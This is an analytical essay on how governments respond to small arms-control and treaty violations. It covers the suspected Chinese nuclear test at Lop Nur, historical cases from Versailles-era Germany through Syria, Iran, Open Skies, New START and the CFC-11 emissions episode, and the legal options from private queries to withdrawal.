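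Even a proven nuclear explosion might have been an accident. CSIS suggests that China may have been checking that a warhead would not go off in an accident, and that such a test may have produced a larger yield than intended. A US safety test in 1957 unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. An accident is less plausible if China conducted several tests, as DiNanno alleged. What the treaty bans is also open to some argument. Liang writes that all the countries that negotiated it understood it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, while CSIS says that it contains no agreed definition of a nuclear test.

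The military value of such a test depends on its yield, the figure the seismic data leave most uncertain. According to Liang's summary of the National Academies' findings, explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its designs and test compact warheads. China has carried out only 45 declared tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States, so it has more to learn from each new one.

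### From "an equal basis" to site visits

President Trump announced on 30 October 2025, three months before the accusation, that the United States would resume testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon played this down. In Geneva, DiNanno mentioned the announcement just before he described the Chinese tests, which made it easier for Beijing to call the charge a pretext.

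Ford reads "equal basis" as permission for small explosions like those he believes China and Russia conduct. He supports such tests because he does not want the United States to hold back while its rivals learn from theirs. Rombach and the CSIS analysts reply that the United States already has the most test data and the best computer models, so its rivals would gain more if everyone resumed testing. Their argument is more persuasive about full-scale tests than about the small ones Ford has in mind. But even small tests would violate the standard that Washington accuses China of violating. Other countries may also follow the American example. Osugi notes that after Trump's announcement, Russia's defence minister proposed preparing for tests in the Arctic.

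By the autumn of 2026, Washington was also pursuing the matter in private talks with China. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the talks covered China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. Officials met alongside international gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to a summary of the same report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The Americans asked China to respond to the accusation and proposed radiation sensors, seismic instruments and advance notice of missile launches.

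On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. It also released radioactive tracers, as The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports. Tracers let scientists study how gas from a hidden test might move through rock.

A week later it emerged that the two governments had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. One source told CNN that China had raised the idea first, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. The talks had covered weapons laboratories, and the source said Washington would be open to discussing test sites too. Mediafax's *Mișcare surprinzătoare între SUA și China* reports that some American officials suspected Beijing only wanted a friendly atmosphere before the next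 summits. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

CSIS recommended reciprocal visits to the American, Chinese and Russian nuclear test sites. It also suggested that if Washington insisted on testing, the three countries might allow monitored explosions below about 500 tons. That would bring the rule closer to what the worldwide monitoring network can detect. But a 10-kiloton explosion in a suitable underground cavity could look like a 500-ton one to distant sensors, so the limit would be hard to enforce without instruments at the sites.

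### What better measurement could settle

The Joint Verification Experiment worked because the main doubt in the 1980s was about a number that applied to every test at Semipalatinsk. Once scientists had a better value for it, they could re-estimate the yields of old explosions as well as new ones. A joint measurement was also easy to arrange because both governments were still testing and admitted that the explosions were nuclear.

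A similar experiment at Lop Nur would be less informative. Chinese and American scientists could set off a chemical explosion of known size there and see what the station in Kazakhstan recorded. This would improve the estimate of the coupled yield and might show whether the signal of June 2020 came from the test site. It could not show whether the 2020 explosion took place in a cavity or whether the device was nuclear. Inspectors could determine that only if they had access to the right tunnel and traces of radioactivity had survived for more than six years. The treaty would provide for inspections if it were in force. For now, experiments like the one in Nevada will mostly help to detect future tests.

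Secret intelligence might do more to settle what happened in 2020 than any new instrument, but Washington would risk exposing its sources by publishing it. If the evidence stays secret, outsiders must judge the accusation by its seismic data, which may be the weakest part of the case. Rombach urges Germany to reach its own assessment, but a German analyst can hardly get further than NORSAR did using the published evidence. Beijing can also dismiss the charge without explaining any particular document or photograph. Russia used the lack of published proof in much the same way in the dispute over its 9M729 missile.

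Secrecy also removes a check on the accuser's mistakes. Outside scientists could challenge the yellow rain charge because they could examine samples and look for another source of the yellow spots. If American analysts have made a comparable mistake about Lop Nur, nobody outside the government can find it.

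## Do small violations grow when nobody answers them?

Even if China did set off a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur in 2020, a test that small would have changed little by itself. The usual reason for responding is that a larger violation will follow if nobody does. Schelling illustrates this with a child who is told to stay out of the water, dips his feet in, and gradually wades deeper when nobody stops him, but the example doesn't show how often governments behave this way.

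The escalation claim is that a larger violation is more likely if the other parties know about a small one and leave it unanswered than if they respond. An unanswered breach that later grew is not enough to prove this, because the violator might have gone further even if the other parties had responded.

### Four ways a breach can lead to something worse

A violator may learn from unanswered breaches that the other side lacks resolve. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be firm, answering 80% of small breaches, or soft, answering 20%. After one breach goes unanswered, it should put the chance that the rival is firm at 20%, and after two, at about 6%. It learns much less if firm governments also let most small breaches pass. If a firm rival answers only 30% of them, one unanswered breach lowers the chance from 50% to 47%. Failure to answer a breach that the rival never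 noticed is not evidence of weak resolve, although it may show the violator that monitoring is poor.

The gains from small violations can also add up even if the violator never becomes bolder. A government that illegally trains 200 pilots a year has 1,000 after five years.

Carnegie and Carson warn that other parties may copy a breach they see go unanswered. The injured side may also wait until it loses patience and then react more harshly than it would have at first, even if the violation hasn't grown.

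| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The violator learns about resolve | It becomes bolder after a known breach passes, and stops after a response | It planned the larger breach beforehand, or grows just as fast after responses |
| Gains add up | Steps of similar size together create a new capability | The breaches leave nothing behind, as with late reports |
| Others copy | Other parties' breaches rise after a publicised one passes | Their behaviour doesn't change |
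| The injured side reacts harder later | Its response is out of proportion to the latest breach | Its response fits the latest breach |

### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control checked the army's limits, and separate commissions covered the navy and aviation. Inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. But the Allies also required Germany to set up a liaison committee, whose first head was a Prussian general strongly opposed to the treaty. Koch and colleagues describe how the committee's officers blocked or delayed visits. The Germans nearly always had advance warning of inspections that were meant to be a surprise.

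In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its banned general staff, was training volunteers, held too much equipment and had not reorganised its police. Britain and France had hinted that they would withdraw their troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory. They kept them there for another year, then withdrew them, encouraged by the Locarno security pact of October 1925, although the compliance questions were still open. The inspectors left in January 1927, and the League of Nations, which took over their task, did nothing.

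The inspectors missed other work altogether. From 1925, designers from the arms firm Krupp, working under a false name, developed tanks that they called "tractors". Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the cooperation with the Soviets to the German parliament in December 1926. The Allies had long known about the other evasions in his speech, but they still withdrew the inspectors a month later. Some of the most useful work may not have broken the treaty, which did not explicitly forbid German firms from making weapons abroad.

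Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles are strong evidence that small gains can add up. Koch and colleagues judge that no violation in the 1920s had a dramatic military effect by itself, but together they gave Hitler designs, factories and trained men to build on. By 1934 the parts for twelve submarines were ready for assembly. In March 1935 Hitler repudiated the treaty's military limits and announced an army of 500,000.

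The evidence that Germany learned from Allied weakness is more mixed. In 1920 it quickly met most Allied demands when the Allies threatened to occupy more territory, and it accepted a similar ultimatum in 1921. After the inspectors left, Germany sped up its production of banned weapons, and Krupp's secret design office moved back to the firm's main works in Essen. But cheating was also easier without inspectors, so the Germans may have done this without changing their minds about Allied resolve. And the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, had rebuilt the general staff almost at once, before the Allies had let any violation pass.

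Hitler's later gambles fit the learning mechanism better. In February 1935 Britain and France offered him a new treaty with equal limits, and a month later he renounced the old ones. That June, Britain agreed to let him build a navy up to 35% as large as its own. In March 1936 he sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, although his generals expected the much stronger French army to respond. His violations were large and open, and his new government had wanted to rearm from the start, so they are weak evidence of how a minor evasion becomes a major one.

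Harsh responses also caused problems. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany shut out their inspectors for most of the year. Koch and colleagues suggest that threats of occupation worked in the short term but may have deepened German resentment of the treaty.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. By April 2014, villagers in the north-west were reporting that helicopters had dropped containers of chlorine on them.

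Chlorine suited a government that wanted to deny its attacks. It has many civilian uses, so members of the convention do not have to declare it, but they may not use it as a weapon. Many of the attacks killed few people or none. They were small only in that they did little to the security of other treaty members, and they were never minor to the people who breathed the gas. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019, most of them with chlorine, and attributed about 98% to the government. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who applied a stricter standard, have found about 20 cases in which a chemical attack happened or was likely.

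In September 2014 the inspectors concluded that somebody was using chlorine "systematically and repeatedly", but they had no mandate to say who. The UN Security Council created a joint team to identify those responsible in August 2015, and in 2016 the team attributed three chlorine attacks to the Syrian government. Syria and Russia rejected its findings. On 28 February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions. Five weeks later, Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin and killed more than 80 people. The joint team blamed the government for that attack too, and Russia used its veto to end the team's mandate in November.

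The short time between the veto and the sarin attack does not show that one led to the other. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had also used sarin at nearby Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March, which makes the gap even shorter. But Syria had used sarin on a far larger scale in 2013, and it could use it again only because it had hidden some of its programme when it joined the convention, before any chlorine attack had been overlooked. Unpunished chlorine attacks might explain why Syria thought it could use sarin again, but not why it still had the means. Rebels had also begun an offensive in the area in March 2017, which gave the government a military reason to use sarin.

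Inspectors had investigated the chlorine attacks, governments had condemned them, and a UN team had named Syria as the culprit. But Syria had faced no serious penalty, so the case is a better test of accusation without punishment than of no response at all.

Three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which the attacking aircraft had flown. Investigators have not confirmed any sarin attack since, but chlorine attacks continued. On 7 April 2018, gas cylinders fell on residential buildings in Douma, near Damascus, and killed 40 to 70 people, according to CSIS. Russian and Syrian outlets spread several contradictory explanations while inspectors faced delays in reaching the sites. The inspectors' final report, which found chlorine but no nerve agent, appeared almost a year later.

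This time, governments responded before the attack had been proven. American, British and French forces bombed three Syrian sites a week after it, and in June the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW a team to identify attackers. Reports of chlorine attacks then became rare. Syria seemed to be learning which chemicals would bring air strikes, first sarin and then chlorine. But it also captured Douma within days of the attack and most of the rebel areas in the south by that summer, so it had less use for chlorine anyway.

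### Iran's announced steps

Iran's breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal also grew in stages, but Iran announced them. After the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran kept to the main limits for another year. Then it said it would drop some of them every 60 days unless the remaining parties, especially the Europeans, made up for its lost trade. It said it could reverse these steps and argued that they were not violations because the deal let it stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned.

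| Date | Iran's step | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the limits on its uranium stock (300 kg) and enrichment level (3.67%) | Washington ends exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
| September–November 2019 | Drops limits on centrifuge research and resumes enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant | The Europeans fail to restore Iran's trade |
| January 2020 | Drops limits on the number of centrifuges | The United States kills General Qasem Soleimani |
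| January 2021 | Enriches uranium to 20% | Assassins kill the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
| April 2021 | Enriches uranium to 60% | Sabotage damages the Natanz enrichment plant |

Iran's breaches of the nuclear deal grew even though they drew a response. Inspectors reported them, the Europeans began the deal's formal dispute procedure in January 2020, and the United States kept adding sanctions. Iran was using the breaches as bargaining pressure, so it needed other governments to notice them, and when a small step won no concession, it took a larger one. Someone who saw only the dates and enrichment levels could easily mistake this pattern for a violator testing how much it could get away with.

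In 2016, while the United States was still in the nuclear deal, Iran twice went over the limit on heavy water and shipped out the excess both times. In 2019 it had the same president and was under the same agreement, but it was no longer getting the trade it had been promised and had less to lose.

Iran's gains also added up. It announced no new step between January and November 2020, but its centrifuges kept running, and its stock of enriched uranium reached about 12 times the limit. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, containing roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month.

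### Land grabs

Territorial disputes offer far more cases than arms control does. The political scientist Dan Altman collected data on faits accomplis, in which a state takes a limited piece of land and hopes that the other side will accept the loss rather than fight. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that he counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a state gained land by publicly threatening force. He left out attempts to take land by overwhelming the defender, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

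In 28 of the 112 cases, the victim was trying to retake land it had just lost. The other 84 were original seizures, and victims immediately tried to recover the land after a third of them. Most of the seizures did not start wars. The totals count each seizure separately, so they do not show how often a state that kept one piece of land later took another.

Small seizures have not become much more or less frequent. Of the 112 small seizures, 82 took place from 1945 onwards, and the rate was about 1.1 a year both before and after 1945, although the number of states has roughly tripled. Altman found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that states now tend to choose small places with few inhabitants and no garrison, which reduces the risk of war without removing it. A state that chooses its target this way may be looking for the most it can take without a fight. If so,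 it could stay just below that limit for years and never escalate.

In 1976 Argentina set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited South Atlantic island that Britain claimed, and called it a scientific station. Britain protested but left the base alone. In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain to accept that too. Britain sent a fleet, recaptured the islands and then removed the base on Southern Thule. This sequence is consistent with Argentina wrongly concluding from the first response that it could go further, and with Britain reacting much more forcefully when it did. But the invasion may also have had other causes. Britain had announced in 1981 that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship from the area, and Argentina's military rulers badly needed a popular success.

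Governments sometimes seize land for reasons other than gaining territory or testing a rival. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that many seizures since 1945 stem from career incentives within armed forces, because officers want to be seen taking territory. A foreign protest might do little to stop an officer who expects a promotion. The same could be true of a laboratory director who carries out a banned experiment to impress the ministry.

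Little evidence suggests that states copy conquests that go uncondemned. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009) found that other countries had not condemned most conquests since the Second World War, and had openly accepted conquests about as often as they condemned them. Conquest still stayed fairly rare. But fear of war may have held back states that wanted to copy the conquerors, so states could still copy violations when the risks are lower.

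Territorial seizures are only a rough guide to treaty compliance. A state that loses an island knows it and usually knows who took it. The taker also has to hold the island openly, while a treaty violator can hide a missile or stop an experiment without admitting that it took place. Deniability therefore plays a much smaller part in Altman's cases than in most arms control disputes.

### The breaches that stopped

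Historians study violations of the Treaty of Versailles because of what followed, and pay much less attention to a state that broke a rule once, met no response and never did it again. South Korea's enrichment experiments stopped, but they are publicly known only because the government declared them years later and inspectors investigated.

The historical record can make leaving small violations unanswered look more dangerous than it is if it omits many that never grew. Suppose 100 small violations go unanswered and 20 of them grow. If all 20 enter the record but only 10 of the other 80 do, then 67% of the recorded cases grew, although the true rate was 20%. Violations that governments answered are more likely to be recorded whether or not they grow. If 20% of those grow too, answering will appear to prevent escalation even though it made no difference.

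Koch and colleagues concede that their cases may be a skewed sample because all of them involve noncompliance, but they reply that very few arms control agreements have escaped violation. This reply only explains the lack of agreements that nobody broke. To learn whether failing to respond makes violations grow, they would need cases in which violations stayed small.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because governments are more likely to answer violations that look dangerous. Suppose there are 100 dangerous violators and 100 careless ones, and that a response halves the chance of escalation for both.

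| | Answered | Share that grow | Unanswered | Share that grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous violators | 80 | 30% | 20 | 60% |
| Careless violators | 20 | 5% | 80 | 10% |
| All violators | 100 | 25% | 100 | 20% |

In this example, answered violations grow more often overall, even though answering made growth less likely for each kind of violator. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that answering violations makes them grow.

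Better data could reduce both problems. The archives of consultative commissions contain many complaints that came to nothing, so researchers could follow every complaint instead of starting with the famous failures. They could also compare similar breaches, some of which happened while an election or an unrelated crisis distracted the injured government. Whether the government responded would then depend less on how dangerous the breach looked.

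### Which mechanism has the best support?

The evidence is strongest for the claim that small gains add up. Germany's trained pilots and Iran's uranium were useful whether or not either government had concluded anything about its rivals' resolve. This explanation needs few assumptions, but it applies only when a breach leaves something behind, such as material, equipment or skill. Filing reports late, even repeatedly, does not by itself produce a weapon. Stopping the activity also matters more than merely responding to it, since Iran's stock grew through years of protests and sanctions.

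The evidence that violators learn about other states' resolve from how they respond is moderate at best. Germany yielded to credible threats of occupation, and Syria seems to have given up sarin after the American missile strike. But both governments were responding to force or the threat of it, which no government would use over a stray missile. Neither case shows that a diplomatic protest would have had the same effect, or that failing to protest would have done harm.

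In a few cases, the injured state waited and then reacted more strongly. Britain did so in 1982 over the Falklands, and the United States let years pass between first suspecting Russia's 9M729 missile and deciding to leave the INF Treaty. The evidence that other states copy unanswered violations is the weakest, partly because few people have looked for it in arms control.

None of these cases clearly shows a state that was content with a minor breach and moved on to a major one because nobody objected. Germany's generals, Syria's government and Argentina's rulers all had larger aims before any breach went unanswered. Silence may have made those aims easier to pursue, but there is little evidence that it created them.

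## What responses lie between silence and leaving the treaty?

A government that suspects a small violation can respond in at least nine ways. The table lists them roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Can the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the anomaly | An unexplained reading | Almost none while the record stays private | Yes, by adding the explanation |
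| Ask in private | A reason to ask | Some irritation, and a hint about what monitors can see | Yes |
| Use the consultative commission | A specific question about a specific rule | A little more, because the question goes on an official record | Yes, the parties can close the matter |
| Request access | A place worth checking | Disruption and exposed secrets at an innocent site | Partly, since inspectors cannot forget what they saw |
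| Publish a finding | Evidence that outsiders can check | Harm to the accused state's reputation, then to the accuser's | Only in part, by a public correction |
| Take a matching measure | A likely breach if the measure is lawful anyway, a real one if not | Lost cooperation, and possibly a breach by the accuser | Yes, if the government plans for it |
| Impose sanctions | Proof that persuades other countries | Economic harm to innocent people | Yes in law, but often slowly |
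| Suspend the treaty | A material breach | Loss of limits and monitoring, and a breach by the accuser | Yes, if the other side also returns |
| Withdraw | Usually only a statement of reasons | Loss of the whole treaty | Rarely |

Milder steps also produce evidence that a government needs before it takes harsher ones. Suppose an alarm leaves a government 15% sure of a violation. Rather than make a public accusation at that level of confidence, it first asks for an explanation. Innocent states can give one that checks out 80% of the time, and violators 20% of the time. If the other state gives no good explanation, the government should be 41% sure. If it then requests an equally informative visit, and that also fails to clear the matter up, it should be 74% sure. A third failed check would bring it to 92%, provided the checks err independently.

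### What the law allows

Lawyers distinguish retorsion from countermeasures. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as cancelling a courtesy or ending voluntary aid. A government may do this for any reason, so it needs no proof of a breach. A countermeasure would normally break an obligation, such as a duty to share data, but the law excuses it only as a response to an earlier breach by the other side. Suspending or ending a treaty goes further because it removes the obligation itself.

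Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to suspend or end a treaty over a breach only if the breach is material. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it, according to the text reproduced by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states. In a treaty with many members, the other parties can end it only by unanimous agreement. A member especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a serious breach of a disarmament treaty might.

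One small breach of a central rule may count as a material breach even when a hundred late reports do not. Most arms control treaties also have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after a period of notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The party does not have to prove a breach. A government with weak evidence may therefore find it legally easier to leave a treaty than to suspend part of it.

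The rules on countermeasures come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts and tribunals often rely on them as a statement of customary law. A countermeasure must target only the state responsible for a breach and must aim to bring it back into compliance, not to punish it. It may not involve the use of force, and it must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first ask the other to comply, announce its plans and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

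A countermeasure can suspend a different obligation from the one the other state breached. According to a draft of the Commission's commentary on the United Nations website, the injured state may be unable to suspend the same obligation, for example because it has already performed its part. A countermeasure must be proportionate, but it does not have to equal the breach exactly. In 1978 an arbitration tribunal considered a dispute that began when France refused to let the airline Pan Am switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded with a ban on Air France flights to Los Angeles. The ban was economically harsher than the French refusal, but the tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate, because the dispute also raised a principle that mattered to many other American air agreements. By the same reasoning, a government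 could answer a minor treaty breach somewhat more firmly than the damage alone would justify.

A government that takes countermeasures after misreading the evidence has itself broken the treaty, even if its belief was honest. Retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful, is therefore safer when a violation is deniable. Countermeasures are also awkward in treaties with many members, because they cannot excuse a breach of obligations owed to states that complied. A government can withhold a data report from one violator, for example, but resuming nuclear testing would also breach its obligations to the members that complied.

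### Shorter flights over Hawaii

The United States chose unfriendly but lawful acts in a dispute with Russia over the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members make unarmed observation flights over one another's entire territory. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. Flights from the same Russian airfield could otherwise cover 5,500 km. Moscow explained the limit by saying that a Polish aircraft had crossed back and forth over Kaliningrad and disrupted its only international airport (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*). Washington said that observers needed about twice the 500 km limit for full coverage (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*). Moscow said they could still photograph 77–98% of the territory.

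At first, observers protested and flew the shorter route. In 2017 Russia rejected three American flight plans that exceeded the limit. The crews shortened them "under protest" and recorded in their mission reports that they were not giving up any treaty rights. Protesting took almost no effort and made it harder for Russia to argue later that they had accepted the new limit.

In September 2017 Washington announced several measures that it called reversible and consistent with the Open Skies Treaty. It cut the maximum flight distance for Russian missions over Hawaii to 900 km, stopped waiving certain aviation rules, and ended courtesy overnight stays at some airfields. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) says that Russian missions lost access to two Air Force bases. RFE/RL (2017) reported that the restrictions were due to begin on 1 January 2018 and also affected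 flights over Alaska, where the United States keeps missile interceptors. Deep Cuts' *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) calls such steps "reversible countermeasures". But if the treaty allowed them, as Washington said, they were retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) and did not legally depend on a Russian breach.

Russia replied in October 2017 that it would end overnight stays at three of its own airfields and drop several arrangements that had made flights easier. In 2019 American and allied crews tested the Kaliningrad limit three times, and Russia enforced it each time. In February 2020 Russia let a joint American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight exceed the 500 km limit. Moscow presented this as goodwill, according to Arms Control Today. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, called it only "a very slightly longer flight". Three months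 later the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and it left that November, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*. Russia followed in December 2021.

The American measures failed to restore full access within two years. They may have contributed to the longer flight in 2020, but so may ordinary diplomacy, which had settled earlier disputes under the treaty. Four Democratic senators pointed out in 2020 that diplomacy had ended Russian restrictions on flights over Chechnya. The United States left the treaty before it could learn whether Russia would concede more. A reversible measure gives a violator a reason to comply only if the violator expects the other side to lift the measure afterwards. By 2020 the Trump administration was also complaining that the treaty relied on outdated technology and helped Russia gather intelligence.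 Russia could not have resolved those complaints by allowing longer flights over Kaliningrad.

### Withholding data under New START

The United States used true countermeasures in 2023, after Russia refused to resume inspections under New START and President Putin announced that he was suspending the treaty. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld the data report it owed that March. On 1 June it announced that it would also stop telling Russia about changes in the status and location of U.S. missiles and launchers, revoke Russian inspectors' visas and stop sharing telemetry from missile launches. It told Russia about the measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again.

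The risk of misjudging the facts was small, because Russia admitted that it had stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges. Washington also limited its response. It stayed within the treaty's warhead limits and kept notifying Moscow of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which reduced the danger that Russia would mistake a test for an attack.

Russia did not return to compliance before New START expired in February 2026. The American countermeasures denied Russia the kind of data it had stopped supplying, but they put little new pressure on it. Russia must have expected to lose that data when it suspended the treaty during its confrontation with the United States over Ukraine. A matching measure is more persuasive when the violator still wants what the injured state withholds.

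### One large penalty

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a formal remedy that was far too large for a small violation. Any of the other parties could tell the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. All the earlier UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Russia or China could not veto the return of sanctions, because it required no vote. But no party could use this procedure to restore only a small part of the sanctions over a tenth of a tonne of excess heavy water.

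Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. By then Iran's breaches were no longer small, and the power to restore the sanctions was due to expire in October. The three countries offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In effect, they were trying to add an intermediate step that the deal lacked. They did not reach an agreement, and on 19 September only 4 of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got 4 votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, but Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

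The sanctions were easy to restore, but lifting them again requires a new Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The three European governments had also carried out their strongest threat, so they had less to offer or withhold afterwards. A procedure that restored the sanctions in stages would have kept some pressure in reserve, although each stage might have needed a vote that Russia or China could block.

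### The inspection nobody requests

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the treaty makes one hard to block. A member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the nuclear test ban, the requesting state would have to win a vote first.

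Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to a formal accusation. The accuser has to name a site and a suspected breach, which may reveal an intelligence source. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over access, and days may pass before inspectors enter a building, which may be long enough to remove a small quantity of chemicals. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the accused state can claim that the inspection cleared it. It may also request an inspection in return. Because nobody has used the procedure in nearly three decades, the first request would look like an extremely serious charge.

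Members have preferred to ask one another for clarification in private. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends raising concerns early and in confidence, based on the INF Treaty. The possibility of a challenge inspection probably deters some cheating, as supporters of these inspections can argue, but much less if a violator believes that nobody will ever request one.

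Governments make far more use of inspections that imply no accusation than of those that do. New START let each side carry out up to 18 a year without giving a reason. A regime could use such a quota to look into anomalies discreetly. If inspectors make 20 visits a year, choosing 15 sites at random and 5 because of an anomaly, the host cannot tell which visits reflect suspicion. This spares an innocent state public embarrassment, and the inspectors do not have to reveal what prompted a visit.

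### A banned gas returns

The Montreal Protocol's members dealt with a suspected violation more successfully after 2018. They had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall but not stop. They can estimate emissions from measurements of the air. Natural processes destroy about 2% of the atmosphere's CFC-11 each year, so if the total falls more slowly than that, new emissions must be making up the difference.

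In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or about 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in atmospheric circulation could explain part of the slowdown, and demolition of old buildings could release more of the gas, but the team thought unreported production was the most likely cause of the rise in emissions. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the additional emissions came from eastern Asia but did not identify a country.

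The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published stronger evidence from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. They compared spikes in CFC-11 levels with models of where the wind had come from, and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017. This increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for 40–60% of the global rise. The rest remained untraced, partly because much of the world had no suitable stations nearby.

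The Protocol's members responded without formally accusing China. In Quito in November 2018, they adopted a decision that named no country, asked the treaty's expert panels for more information, and called on all members to share data and act against any illegal production. China inspected more than a thousand companies that year and said it had found only small amounts of CFC-11. It promised to punish offenders and later expanded its testing and monitoring. China could blame private firms and act against them without admitting that the state had broken the treaty.

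The emissions then fell quickly. The figures below come from Montzka's group and from Sunyoung Park and colleagues, who published companion studies in 2021.

| CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | Before the rise | At their height | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 54,000 (2002–2012) | About 70,000 (2018) | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,200 (2008–2012) | About 15,000 (2014–2017) | 5,000 |

### Did exposure cause the fall?

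The timing suggests that exposure helped, because emissions dropped sharply in the year after the first reports. But some of the fall in production may have come before Montzka's article appeared. Park's team found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, declined in eastern China a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, and inferred that production fell during 2017 and 2018. China was already closing polluting chemical plants in a wider environmental campaign, which could have shut down some illegal producers even if no one had noticed the gas.

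Exposure also cannot easily explain all of the fall in emissions outside eastern China. Annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, and those from eastern China by about 10,000. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but much of the fall probably took place in other countries or in parts of China that the stations could not observe. Producers there may have stopped because they feared discovery, or for unrelated reasons. Park and colleagues say only that timely reporting and action by Chinese industry and government "perhaps" helped to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

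Exposure therefore probably hastened the end of the illegal production, though nobody can say by how much. It did not undo the violation. Park estimates that foam and other products in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, and the extra CFC-11 will leak out for decades.

China also had less reason to resist than Russia did over its 9M729 missile. The gas was a cheaper ingredient for foam makers but gave the state no military advantage, and the firms were breaking Chinese law too. The case is a good guide to violations by private companies that their government has little interest in protecting, but a poor guide to secret programmes that the government itself ordered.

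### Agreeing on the steps in advance

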